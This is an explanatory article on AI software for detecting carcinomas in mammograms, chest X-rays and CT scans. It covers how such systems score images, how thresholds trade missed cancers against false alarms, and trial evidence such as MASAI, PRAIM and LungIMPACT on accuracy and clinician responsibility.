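# AI detection of carcinomas in medical images: accuracy, remaining uncertainty and the clinician's responsibility

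## How a carcinoma is found and where software enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) for cancer detection is software that analyses a medical image for signs of cancer. The image may be a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a CT scan, a photograph of the skin or a microscope slide of tissue. In most uses, a clinician also examines the image and makes the decision. In a few authorised uses, the software clears a patient without a clinician examining the image. Even an accurate system leaves some doubt about the individual patient, so hospitals have to decide who is responsible for the decision when the result is wrong. Responsibility depends partly on what the software does and what checks follow.

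Breast screening illustrates this well because it has written rules for almost every step. It also has the most robust evidence within breast imaging, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025).

### Carcinoma, screening and diagnosis

A carcinoma, the most common type of cancer, begins in epithelial cells, which cover the inside and outside surfaces of the body. According to the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?*, most cancers of the breast, colon and prostate are adenocarcinomas, which begin in epithelial cells that produce fluid or mucus. Melanoma often appears on the skin but is not a carcinoma, because it begins in the cells that become melanocytes, which make pigment.

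Carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells that have not invaded the surrounding tissue, so the National Cancer Institute does not class it as cancer. Doctors usually treat it because some cases go on to become cancer. Screening programmes tend to include it in their cancer counts. NHS England (2025) reported that breast screening in England found 16,677 cancers in 2023–24, of which only 79.1% were invasive. Two detection rates are therefore comparable only if both include in situ disease or both exclude it.

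Doctors look for carcinomas through screening and early diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines screening as the "presumptive identification" of unrecognised disease in apparently healthy people without symptoms. Early diagnosis starts from a symptom, such as a lump. According to WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), thousands of people are screened for each person examined for early diagnosis. A mammogram can serve either purpose, but even before anyone looks at the images, a woman with a lump is much more likely to have cancer than a woman being screened. In both situations, a pathologist normally confirms the diagnosis by examining a tissue sample under a microscope.

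### One woman's path through screening

The National Health Service (NHS) in England invites women aged 50 up to 71, including those who feel well, for a mammogram every three years. A mammographer takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. If the images are too unclear to read, the service asks the woman back to repeat them. If she mentions a lump, the mammographer records it, and those reading the mammogram can recall her even when it looks normal.

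Two people then read the images. The NHS requires this double reading, and its image-reading guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year for each reader. The second reader can work without seeing the first reader's opinion, but the NHS does not require this, and paperwork sometimes reveals the opinion anyway. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Arbitration can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a cancer that neither reader noticed, because such a case is never sent to arbitration.

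Double reading is expensive. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that it roughly doubles the human labour in a process where the great majority of examinations are negative. Much of the interest in software comes from this cost.

Most women receive a normal result and hear nothing more until their next invitation. Suppose this woman's readers see a small mass and recall her. She goes to an assessment clinic for triple assessment, which consists of further imaging (usually more mammography and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if needed, a needle biopsy. Under the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), a "responsible assessor" takes clinical responsibility for her case and must be satisfied that the team has done every appropriate investigation. A second responsible assessor should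 review the case before sign-off if she has not had a biopsy. If she has, specialists check at a weekly meeting that the imaging, examination and pathology findings agree. She may then return to routine screening, start treatment, have a further biopsy or excision to settle the diagnosis or, in exceptional cases, come back for another assessment within a year.

Most women recalled after a screening mammogram do not have cancer. In 2023–24 the English programme recalled 68,664 women for further checks and found 16,677 cancers, about one for every four women recalled. Cancer is rarer among all women screened. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024–25, or 9.0 per 1,000.

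Software for breast screening is mostly used between the mammogram and the decision to recall. It can sort the cases before anyone reads them, mark the images while a reader works, replace a reader, or recheck the images after the readers have finished. Other products are used later, for instance to classify lesions on ultrasound or to analyse biopsy slides.

### From an image to a score

Most current systems use a neural network, a long chain of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on images whose correct labels they already know. The network produces an output for each image, a formula measures how far that output is from the correct label, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The weights end up encoding whatever patterns separated the labelled groups, rather than rules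 someone wrote for what a tumour looks like. This makes the quality of the labels very important. Transpara, a mammography product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, was trained on material that included biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, according to clearance documents published by the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2024).

Developers can label each image as a whole or mark where each lesion lies. Marking lesions takes expert time but lets the network process small regions at high resolution. Systems that work by region usually have two stages, as *Improving Normal/Abnormal and Benign/Malignant Classifications in Mammography with ROI-Stratified Deep Learning* describes. The first stage finds a candidate region, and the second classifies a patch cut out around it. The search is the weak point because the classifier never receives a lesion that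 the search misses.

A Japanese system gives a fair idea of what happens to a new image. In *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)*, the developers first resized every mammogram to a height of 2,560 pixels and converted it to 256 shades of grey, so that images from different manufacturers were comparable. The image then passed through convolutional layers. These apply small filters across the picture and record how strongly a pattern, such as an edge or a group of bright specks, appears at each place. Next, the network averaged each of these maps into one number and combined the numbers in further layers into a single value, *z*. A last function, the sigmoid, turned *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

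score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, a *z* of 3 about 0.95 and a *z* of −3 about 0.05. The developers describe the result as a probability, which is accurate only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often cancer is present.

Products present their scores differently. Transpara scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10. Mia, from the British company Kheiron, gives a value from 0 to 1 and outlines up to three regions in yellow. Insight MMG, from the Korean company Lunit, scores each breast from 0 to 100%. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, researchers used the higher of each woman's two Lunit scores and, on the company's advice, treated anything above 10% as a recall, whereas 10 is the highest score Transpara can give an examination.

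### From a score to a flag

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, the operating point. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice trades missed cancers against false alarms. The usual measures describe the trade:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the test marks as positive.
- Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom the test marks as negative.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right.
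- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right.

The maker of Transpara tested version 2.1.0 on 5,730 standard two-dimensional mammograms. Sensitivity was 97.4% at the threshold that gave 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80% specificity and 80.8% at 97% specificity. The table below applies those figures to an imaginary 10,000 women, 90 of whom have cancer. Screening in England detects cancer at close to this rate, but the true rate is somewhat higher because screening misses some cancers.

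| | 70% specificity | 80% specificity | 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 88 | 86 | 73 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| No cancer, flagged | 2,973 | 1,982 | 297 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 6,937 | 7,928 | 9,613 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.9% | 4.2% | 19.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.97% | 99.95% | 99.82% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest means that 2,676 fewer healthy women are flagged, but so are 15 fewer women with cancer. Whether this is a good trade-off can't be determined from statistics, because it depends on what a flag leads to. Flagging a healthy woman matters much less if it takes up 30 seconds of a reader's time than if it sends her straight to a clinic.

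Both predictive values should be interpreted with care. The negative predictive value is very high in every column, but cancer is so rare here that software that never flagged anybody would still reach 99.1%. The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common cancer is in the group. The maker's test set contained 750 cancers, about 13% of the mammograms, and at the highest threshold about 80% of flags in such a set would be correct. In the imaginary screening group, the same software at the same threshold would be correct in only about 20% of its flags. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on prevalence, so studies usually report them first, although they can also change when the patients or machines are different.

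### Five roles for software

The simplest role for software is to mark a region of the image and leave the reader to judge how suspicious it is. Older products, which the industry calls computer-aided detection, worked this way. Vara, a Berlin company that sells a newer kind of system, says they produced too many false positives.

Most modern products also score how suspicious each marked area is. The reader sees the outlines and scores while reading the images but still makes the whole decision. Schiaffino and colleagues reproduce two cases from an experiment with 14 radiologists. Four recalled a woman with an invasive cancer when they read unaided, and 11 did so with the software. For another woman, who had no cancer, recalls fell from 12 to seven with the software. These cases show that a mark can change a reader's mind in either direction, but they were selected as illustrations and don't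 show how often the marks help.

When software sorts cases, its score determines how much human attention each one receives. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, mammograms with a Transpara score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a systematic review of 13 studies, reports that the radiologist saw the software's marks for scores of 8 and above.

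Software can also replace one of the two readers. There must then be a rule for disagreements, and that rule matters about as much as the software. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated two versions. In the first, the software's result serves as the second opinion whenever it matches the first reader's, whether for or against recall. In the second, it does so only when both are negative, so a second person still looks at every case the first reader wants to recall. In both versions, a human reviews any disagreement. Some of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed had no such step and counted a woman as recalled if either the reader or the software was positive.

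Finally, software can report low-scoring mammograms as normal without a clinician examining them. Vara has announced European certification for a product that does this. Some simulated schemes also automatically recall the women whose mammograms score highest.

One product can fill several of these roles. Transpara version 1.7.0 sorted cases in MASAI, displayed its results to radiologists in a Spanish study and, in a Danish simulation, classed every mammogram with a score below 5 as normal. In the United States, the FDA has cleared version 2.1.0 only as an aid to physicians, on the condition that they should not base patient management on its output alone. The rules set by a hospital or regulator determine the software's role, and accuracy measured in one role may not hold in another.

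### A flag is not a diagnosis

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, an evaluation of the Mia software in the Grampian region of Scotland. All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading, and the readers could not see the software's results. A panel of senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 women whom the software had flagged but the readers had not recalled. The panel recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those had cancer.

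That is one cancer for every 122 flags. The yield is low partly because two people had already passed these mammograms, so few obvious cancers were left. When the researchers modelled a stricter operating point, the number of flags fell to 896, which still included 10 of the 11 cancers. The panel based more than half of its rejections on a comparison with the woman's earlier mammograms that showed no notable change. This version of Mia could not make that comparison. In most of the other rejections, the outlined area looked benign or was calcium in a blood vessel.

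Some dismissed flags may yet prove correct. A woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, so the reference standard for her is follow-up, and GEMINI was published before its three-year figures for interval cancers were available. Before a false flag can lead to treatment, a reader reviews it, the clinic examines the woman, usually taking a needle biopsy, and a pathologist checks the tissue and may ask for more. If the software and the readers all miss a cancer, the woman has no further checks until she finds a symptom or is next invited for screening.

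## Accuracy in breast screening

Researchers have to follow women for years to count the cancers that screening misses. The strongest study to do this is MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial mentioned above, which compared reading with software against ordinary double reading. Several other large studies also found more cancers with software, but they did not randomise women, so their results are harder to interpret. In all these studies, a radiologist still read every mammogram.

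### How MASAI worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening, of whom 172 declined to take part. After the mammogram, a computer randomly allocated the other 105,934 women, half to each of two groups. The women and the staff taking the images did not know who was in which group. The radiologists knew because the software's results were on their screens, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read.

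In the software group, only 3,800 women (7.2%) had a Transpara score of 10, which required a second reader, so more than 90% of the mammograms had a single reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the marks on the image only after finishing their own reading. The researchers showed the score early so that radiologists would know how common cancer was in the batch they were reading, and would therefore recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among those with high scores.

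The software also labelled roughly the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women with these mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take any difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The radiologists using software found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. Standard double reading found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. The rate with software was 1.29 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.09 to 1.51. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

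The number of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups. In the software group, 772 of 1,110 recalls turned out not to be cancer, compared with 765 of 1,027 in the standard group. The software group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Consensus meetings were about as frequent in both groups.

A higher detection rate is less useful if the extra cancers are harmless. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the invasive ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The software group had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the group screened without it. These cancers lack the three receptors that doctors test for when choosing treatment, and they tend to have a poor prognosis. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase, with three cases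 in each group. Screening with software found fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31, compared with 40 without software), but that difference could easily be chance.

The benefit may have grown as the trial went on. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) checked safety in the first 80,000 or so women and let the trial continue. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates at that point as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, an increase of about 20% that fell just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software, or came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial was not designed to test them.

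### Interval cancers and the 12% claim

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result, the rate of interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group, or about 82 and 93 women. The rate was therefore 12% lower in the software group (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

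MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers would accept the software only if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. They allowed this margin because using the software meant far less reading. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%, and the software passed narrowly.

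Showing a reduction is harder, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1, and it does not. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result as an absolute difference: 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. News reports often left out this uncertainty. ecancer, an oncology news site, stated that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also described the 12% as a reduction. The 12% is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with no effect. If the rates stayed the same, a trial would need about five times as many women, or more than half a million, for the interval to exclude zero.

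The interval cancers in the software group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer were larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only as descriptions. They are encouraging but too small to be strong evidence.

Sensitivity did differ significantly. It was 80.5% with software and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It may seem odd that sensitivity clearly improved when interval cancers did not clearly fall. The reason lies in how the researchers calculated it:

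sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) in the software group and 262 / (262 + 93) in the standard group. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the roughly 11 fewer interval cancers. The software group had about 65 more cancers overall, although random allocation should have made the groups nearly alike. Chance may account for some of these. Others are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. All three would raise sensitivity calculated this way, so it doesn't measure how much the women benefited.

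### What this means for 1,000 women

The MASAI results can be turned into what happens to 1,000 women who go for screening.

| Per 1,000 women | Radiologists with software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, cancer found | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Cleared, cancer diagnosed later | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Cleared, no cancer diagnosed later | 977.5 | 978.8 |

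Radiologists using AI software recall about 21 of every 1,000 women screened, and about six of those recalled have cancer. A recalled woman's chance of having cancer is about 30%, compared with 25.5% under standard reading. Of the 979 women they clear, an average of 1.55 are later diagnosed with an interval cancer, or about one in 630, compared with about one in 560 under standard reading.

In the software group, about eight women in 1,000 (one in 126) had a cancer found either at screening or in the following two years. That was the risk before anybody looked at the images. A clear result cuts it to about a fifth of that, but not to zero, so a woman who finds a lump a year later should not take the earlier result as a reason to wait.

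The third row of the table is only a rough count of mistakes. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, or grew quickly afterwards, and no reader could have found them. The count also omits slow-growing cancers that everyone overlooked until the next mammogram, because these are not interval cancers.

All these figures describe radiologists and software working together. If a score of 10 had meant automatic recall, the software alone would have recalled 72 women per 1,000 instead of 21, with many more false alarms. Even if every cancer in the group, including the interval cancers, had been among the 3,800 women with that score, only about one in nine of them would have had cancer. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that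 the final decision should stay with radiologists.

That seems right for this way of using the software, but MASAI can't show how much each part of it contributed. For example, no group had a single radiologist working without software, so nobody knows how many of the extra cancers were found because of the marks on the images and how many because the radiologists knew the score. The trial also used one product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women, so its results may not fully apply elsewhere.

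### PRAIM: a second look in everyday screening

The largest of these studies, PRAIM, took place in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study involved 119 radiologists and used machines from five manufacturers, which makes it closer to ordinary practice than MASAI. The software was Vara MG, and Vara is one of the researchers' affiliations.

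Two readers still examined each woman's mammograms. If a radiologist chose to use the software, it tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal in the worklist before she opened them. It also checked for possible mistakes with a feature that Vara calls the safety net. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks. If she judged it unsuspicious but the software's score was above a high threshold, an alert outlined the suspicious area, and she had to change or confirm her decision.

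This design avoids interrupting radiologists about findings they have already noticed. The software scored 3,959 mammograms above the threshold, about 1.5% of those in the software group, but the alert appeared for only 2,233. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases. After the usual consensus conference, 541 of these women went for further tests, and 204 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a much higher yield than the one in 122 in GEMINI. However, GEMINI used a lower threshold and looked only at women whom two readers had already cleared.

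Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, because the alert appeared when one radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and under double reading the other might still have caught the cancer. There is also no information yet on the alerts that radiologists rejected. Some may have marked cancers that a second look should have found, but follow-up is needed to find out.

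In the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with this tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a high score.

### What follows from letting radiologists choose

In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with the software, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. These figures are adjusted, and the difference between them and the raw figures is important.

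Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read all the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted, and because it was easier to discuss a suspicious case with colleagues when everyone had marked it in the same program. This habit gave the software group more of the easy cases. The software had tagged 59.4% of that group's mammograms as normal, compared with 53.3% in the group without it.

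The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that corrected for this. They estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with the software, based on who the radiologists were and whether the mammogram carried the tag. They gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have been read with or without the software, and very little to those read by pairs of radiologists who almost always or almost never used it.

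| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubles the difference in cancers found and turns a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may still be right, since a higher share of easy cases would tend to hide a benefit in detection, and radiologists differ a great deal in how often they recall women. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect and showed almost none (0.8%). But such a correction can account only for influences that the researchers have identified and recorded. If radiologists also chose their viewer for some other reason connected with cancer risk, part of the bias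 would remain. The rise in detection is fairly convincing, since the raw figures and MASAI also show an increase, but the finding that recalls did not rise depends much more on the statistical model.

PRAIM also differs from MASAI in the kind of cancer found. More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show how many of the extra findings prevented a later diagnosis.

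### Replacing a reader or adding one

ScreenTrustCAD, run at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, avoided the problem of choice by giving every woman every kind of reading. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that it included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 and used Lunit's Insight software. Two radiologists and the software each judged every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the software's findings. This design let the researchers work out afterwards what any combination of readers would have found.

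*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists detected 250 of the cancers, one radiologist plus the software detected 261, and all three together detected 269. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the ratio for replacing one radiologist as 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09), which was non-inferior. The software was also non-inferior as the only initial reader, at 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04), but radiologists still decided in the consensus discussion whether to recall the woman.

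De Vries and colleagues reported that the recall rate in ScreenTrustCAD was 4% lower with one radiologist and the software than with two radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the software had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The software may have been more accurate, or the consensus group may have been stricter about recalling women whom only the software had flagged.

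*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15,356 women at a German screening unit that added the AI software Transpara as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing Transpara's result. The consensus conference then discussed the cases they had selected and every case that Transpara had scored 10. The two radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers, and the software raised this to 115. Finding the 10 extra cancers meant discussing 861 more cases and recalling 149 more women for tests, or roughly 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

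The readers and the software missed different cancers. Of the 10 cancers that only the software caught, nine were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of them triple-negative. It caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average reader caught seven. In MASAI, by contrast, the software group had fewer lobular cancers, but the numbers in both studies are small. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential, and the triple-negative cases support keeping at least one. Their sensitivity figures are too high for both the readers and the software, because they count only cancers that somebody found. Follow-up is needed to show how many cancers both readers and the software missed.

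Other studies have found broadly similar results. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that using software in Hungary to look for cancers after two readers had finished led to the detection of 0.7 to 1.6 more per 1,000 women. In Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study reported 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.01 without. The Australian state of New South Wales now uses software in place of one of the two readers for every woman's first mammogram. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that callbacks fell by 20% during the gradual introduction, but this is weak evidence about accuracy without a comparison of cancers found or missed.

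*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and obtains a 13% increase in detection, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise, but advises readers not to use this figure. The three studies were designed to answer different questions, so their average does not describe any real way of screening. Only MASAI randomised women. A further trial, AITIC, tests a separate approach in which software clears some women without a clinician looking at their images.

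### The British trial

A much larger randomised trial, EDITH, has begun in the United Kingdom. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, unless they opt out.

*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, describes three groups of equal size. The first has ordinary double reading. In the second, one person reads the mammogram, and the software then replaces the second reader by looking for cancers the first may have missed. In the third, the software scores the mammogram first, as in MASAI. One person reads mammograms with low scores, two people read those with high scores, and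 those with very high scores always go to arbitration. At least one person looks at every mammogram in all three groups, and NHS staff make all the decisions.

The trial randomises by clinic day, so all women who attend a site on the same day have their mammograms read in the same way. Each site uses one product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial. If the software can't read a woman's mammogram, for example because she has implants, two people read it instead, but she still counts in her original group. Keeping her in that group matters for judging how useful the software is in practice, because a product that often can't read mammograms saves less work than one would expect from its accuracy figures.

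EDITH uses a different standard from MASAI. Its main results will be the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. The researchers will treat finding one additional cancer per 1,000 women as worthwhile, and they will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will assess interval cancers later, after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

That later analysis could answer the question MASAI left open. Each comparison between a software group and the standard group will involve about 440,000 women, around four times as many as in MASAI. British women also wait three years between mammograms rather than two or less, so more interval cancers will have time to appear. If software does reduce interval cancers by about 12%, EDITH has a reasonable chance of showing it. The trial should also show whether using software to replace a reader works better or worse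 than using it to sort cases, since both will be tested against the same standard in the same clinics.

### Deaths

Nobody yet knows whether software in breast screening saves lives. MASAI followed women for two years, which is too short to judge deaths from breast cancer, and none of the other studies described here has reported them. Finding cancers while they are small generally improves the outlook, and MASAI's early results are encouraging in that respect. But the benefit depends on how many of the extra cancers found with the software would have become dangerous before the next mammogram.

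Even longer follow-up may not show whether software helps screening prevent more deaths. NHS England estimates that about 2.1 million screenings a year prevent around 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 screenings. At that rate, screening all 53,000 women in one MASAI group once would prevent about 33 deaths. If software made screening 10% more effective, it would prevent three or four more, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between two groups of this size. Even in EDITH, with about 220,000 women in each group, the same improvement would prevent only about 14 more deaths.

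## Accuracy for carcinomas of other organs

MASAI followed patients long enough to count missed cancers, but few studies of other organs do, and many measure something other than cancer. In the lung and bowel, software mostly marks nodules and polyps, most of which are harmless, so it can find many more of them without finding more carcinomas.

### Lung: chest X-rays

A chest X-ray is often the first test for someone with possible lung cancer. Software marks suspicious shapes on it, such as a nodule (a small round spot) or an opacity (an unusually white area). Infections and scars can produce the same shapes, so a patient with a suspicious X-ray normally then has a CT scan.

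The largest randomised trial, LungIMPACT, tested whether software could speed this up. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, the software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue for reporting. On the other days, it analysed the images but did not change their order in the queue.

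On days with prioritisation, staff reported the X-rays after a median of 34 hours instead of 47. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan in both groups, and those with lung cancer received their diagnosis after 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. In NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, a summary from the London research centre that supported the trial, Woznitza blames the later steps, such as CT appointments and clinic slots. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. In that study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

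LungIMPACT can't show whether the software helps staff find more cancers, because the software ran in both groups. But the trial recorded the findings of both the software and the written report for the X-rays of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer.

| Result of the X-ray | People with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Software and report both abnormal | 450 | 38 |
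| Only the report abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Only the software abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Both normal | 33 | 177 |

The software marked 90% of these X-rays as abnormal, and the reports mentioned an abnormality on 85%. The best argument for using the software is the 53 people in the third row, some of whom might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had acted on the flag. However, "abnormal" here means abnormal for any reason, including an enlarged heart.

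The software also raised many false alarms. It disagreed with the report on 28,261 X-rays (30% of the total). Among these, 11,284 of the software's 19,215 opacity flags were counted as false in the trial. Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and recommended a CT scan for suspected lung cancer or a nodule in 1,231. According to the paper's abstract, expert review found something needing action in 6,750 cases, but this figure seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The paper's breakdown gives 4,994.

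Accuracy also depends heavily on the product. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield retrospectively ran seven commercial products on X-rays from 5,235 patients whose GPs had referred them for any reason. Of these patients, 72 had a lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray in hindsight. The most sensitive product found 56 of the 72 and the least sensitive found 15. According to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, the radiologists' original reports had identified a tumour in 43 (59.7%). Three products found more cancers than the radiologists and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists, by between 10 and 2,039.

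Part of this spread comes from the thresholds the manufacturers chose. The products also differed in how well they distinguished cancer from everything else, regardless of threshold. This is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The products' AUCs in Sheffield ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The study used one hospital and one X-ray system, and chest specialists wrote most of the reports, so the products might compare better with radiologists elsewhere.

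Hospitals can also change the results by choosing which findings count. One of the seven products, Annalise, recognises 124 abnormalities. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how NHS trusts in Greater Manchester ran it without affecting care to decide which abnormalities should give an X-ray priority. The best list of priority abnormalities caught 95.9% of cancers that had a visible abnormality, with an estimated specificity of 79.1%. It would therefore flag about one in five people without lung cancer, which may be acceptable for deciding which X-rays are read first but would be a poor way to decide who gets a CT scan.

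### Lung: nodules on CT

CT shows much smaller nodules than X-ray. Screening with low-dose CT reduces deaths from lung cancer in people at high risk, but it also finds many nodules that will never cause harm. Some software finds nodules, and some estimates how likely a nodule is to be malignant.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* reports a randomised trial in Seoul of software that finds and measures nodules. The trial included 911 people who had booked a general health check in 2025. Radiologists reported nodules that normally need follow-up in 16.9% of people with the software and 10.3% without it. They recommended another CT scan for 15.3% with the software and 7.4% without it. Reading took about three minutes in both groups.

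The software led to about eight more repeat scans for every 100 people, but nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during a median follow-up of about seven months. This is too short to prove that the extra nodules were harmless, because some lung cancers grow slowly. These people had no symptoms and had not been selected for high risk, so the balance of benefit and harm could be better in a screening programme for heavy smokers. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, also found that radiologists detect more nodules with software. The number of false positives per scan rose in four of the five studies that counted them.

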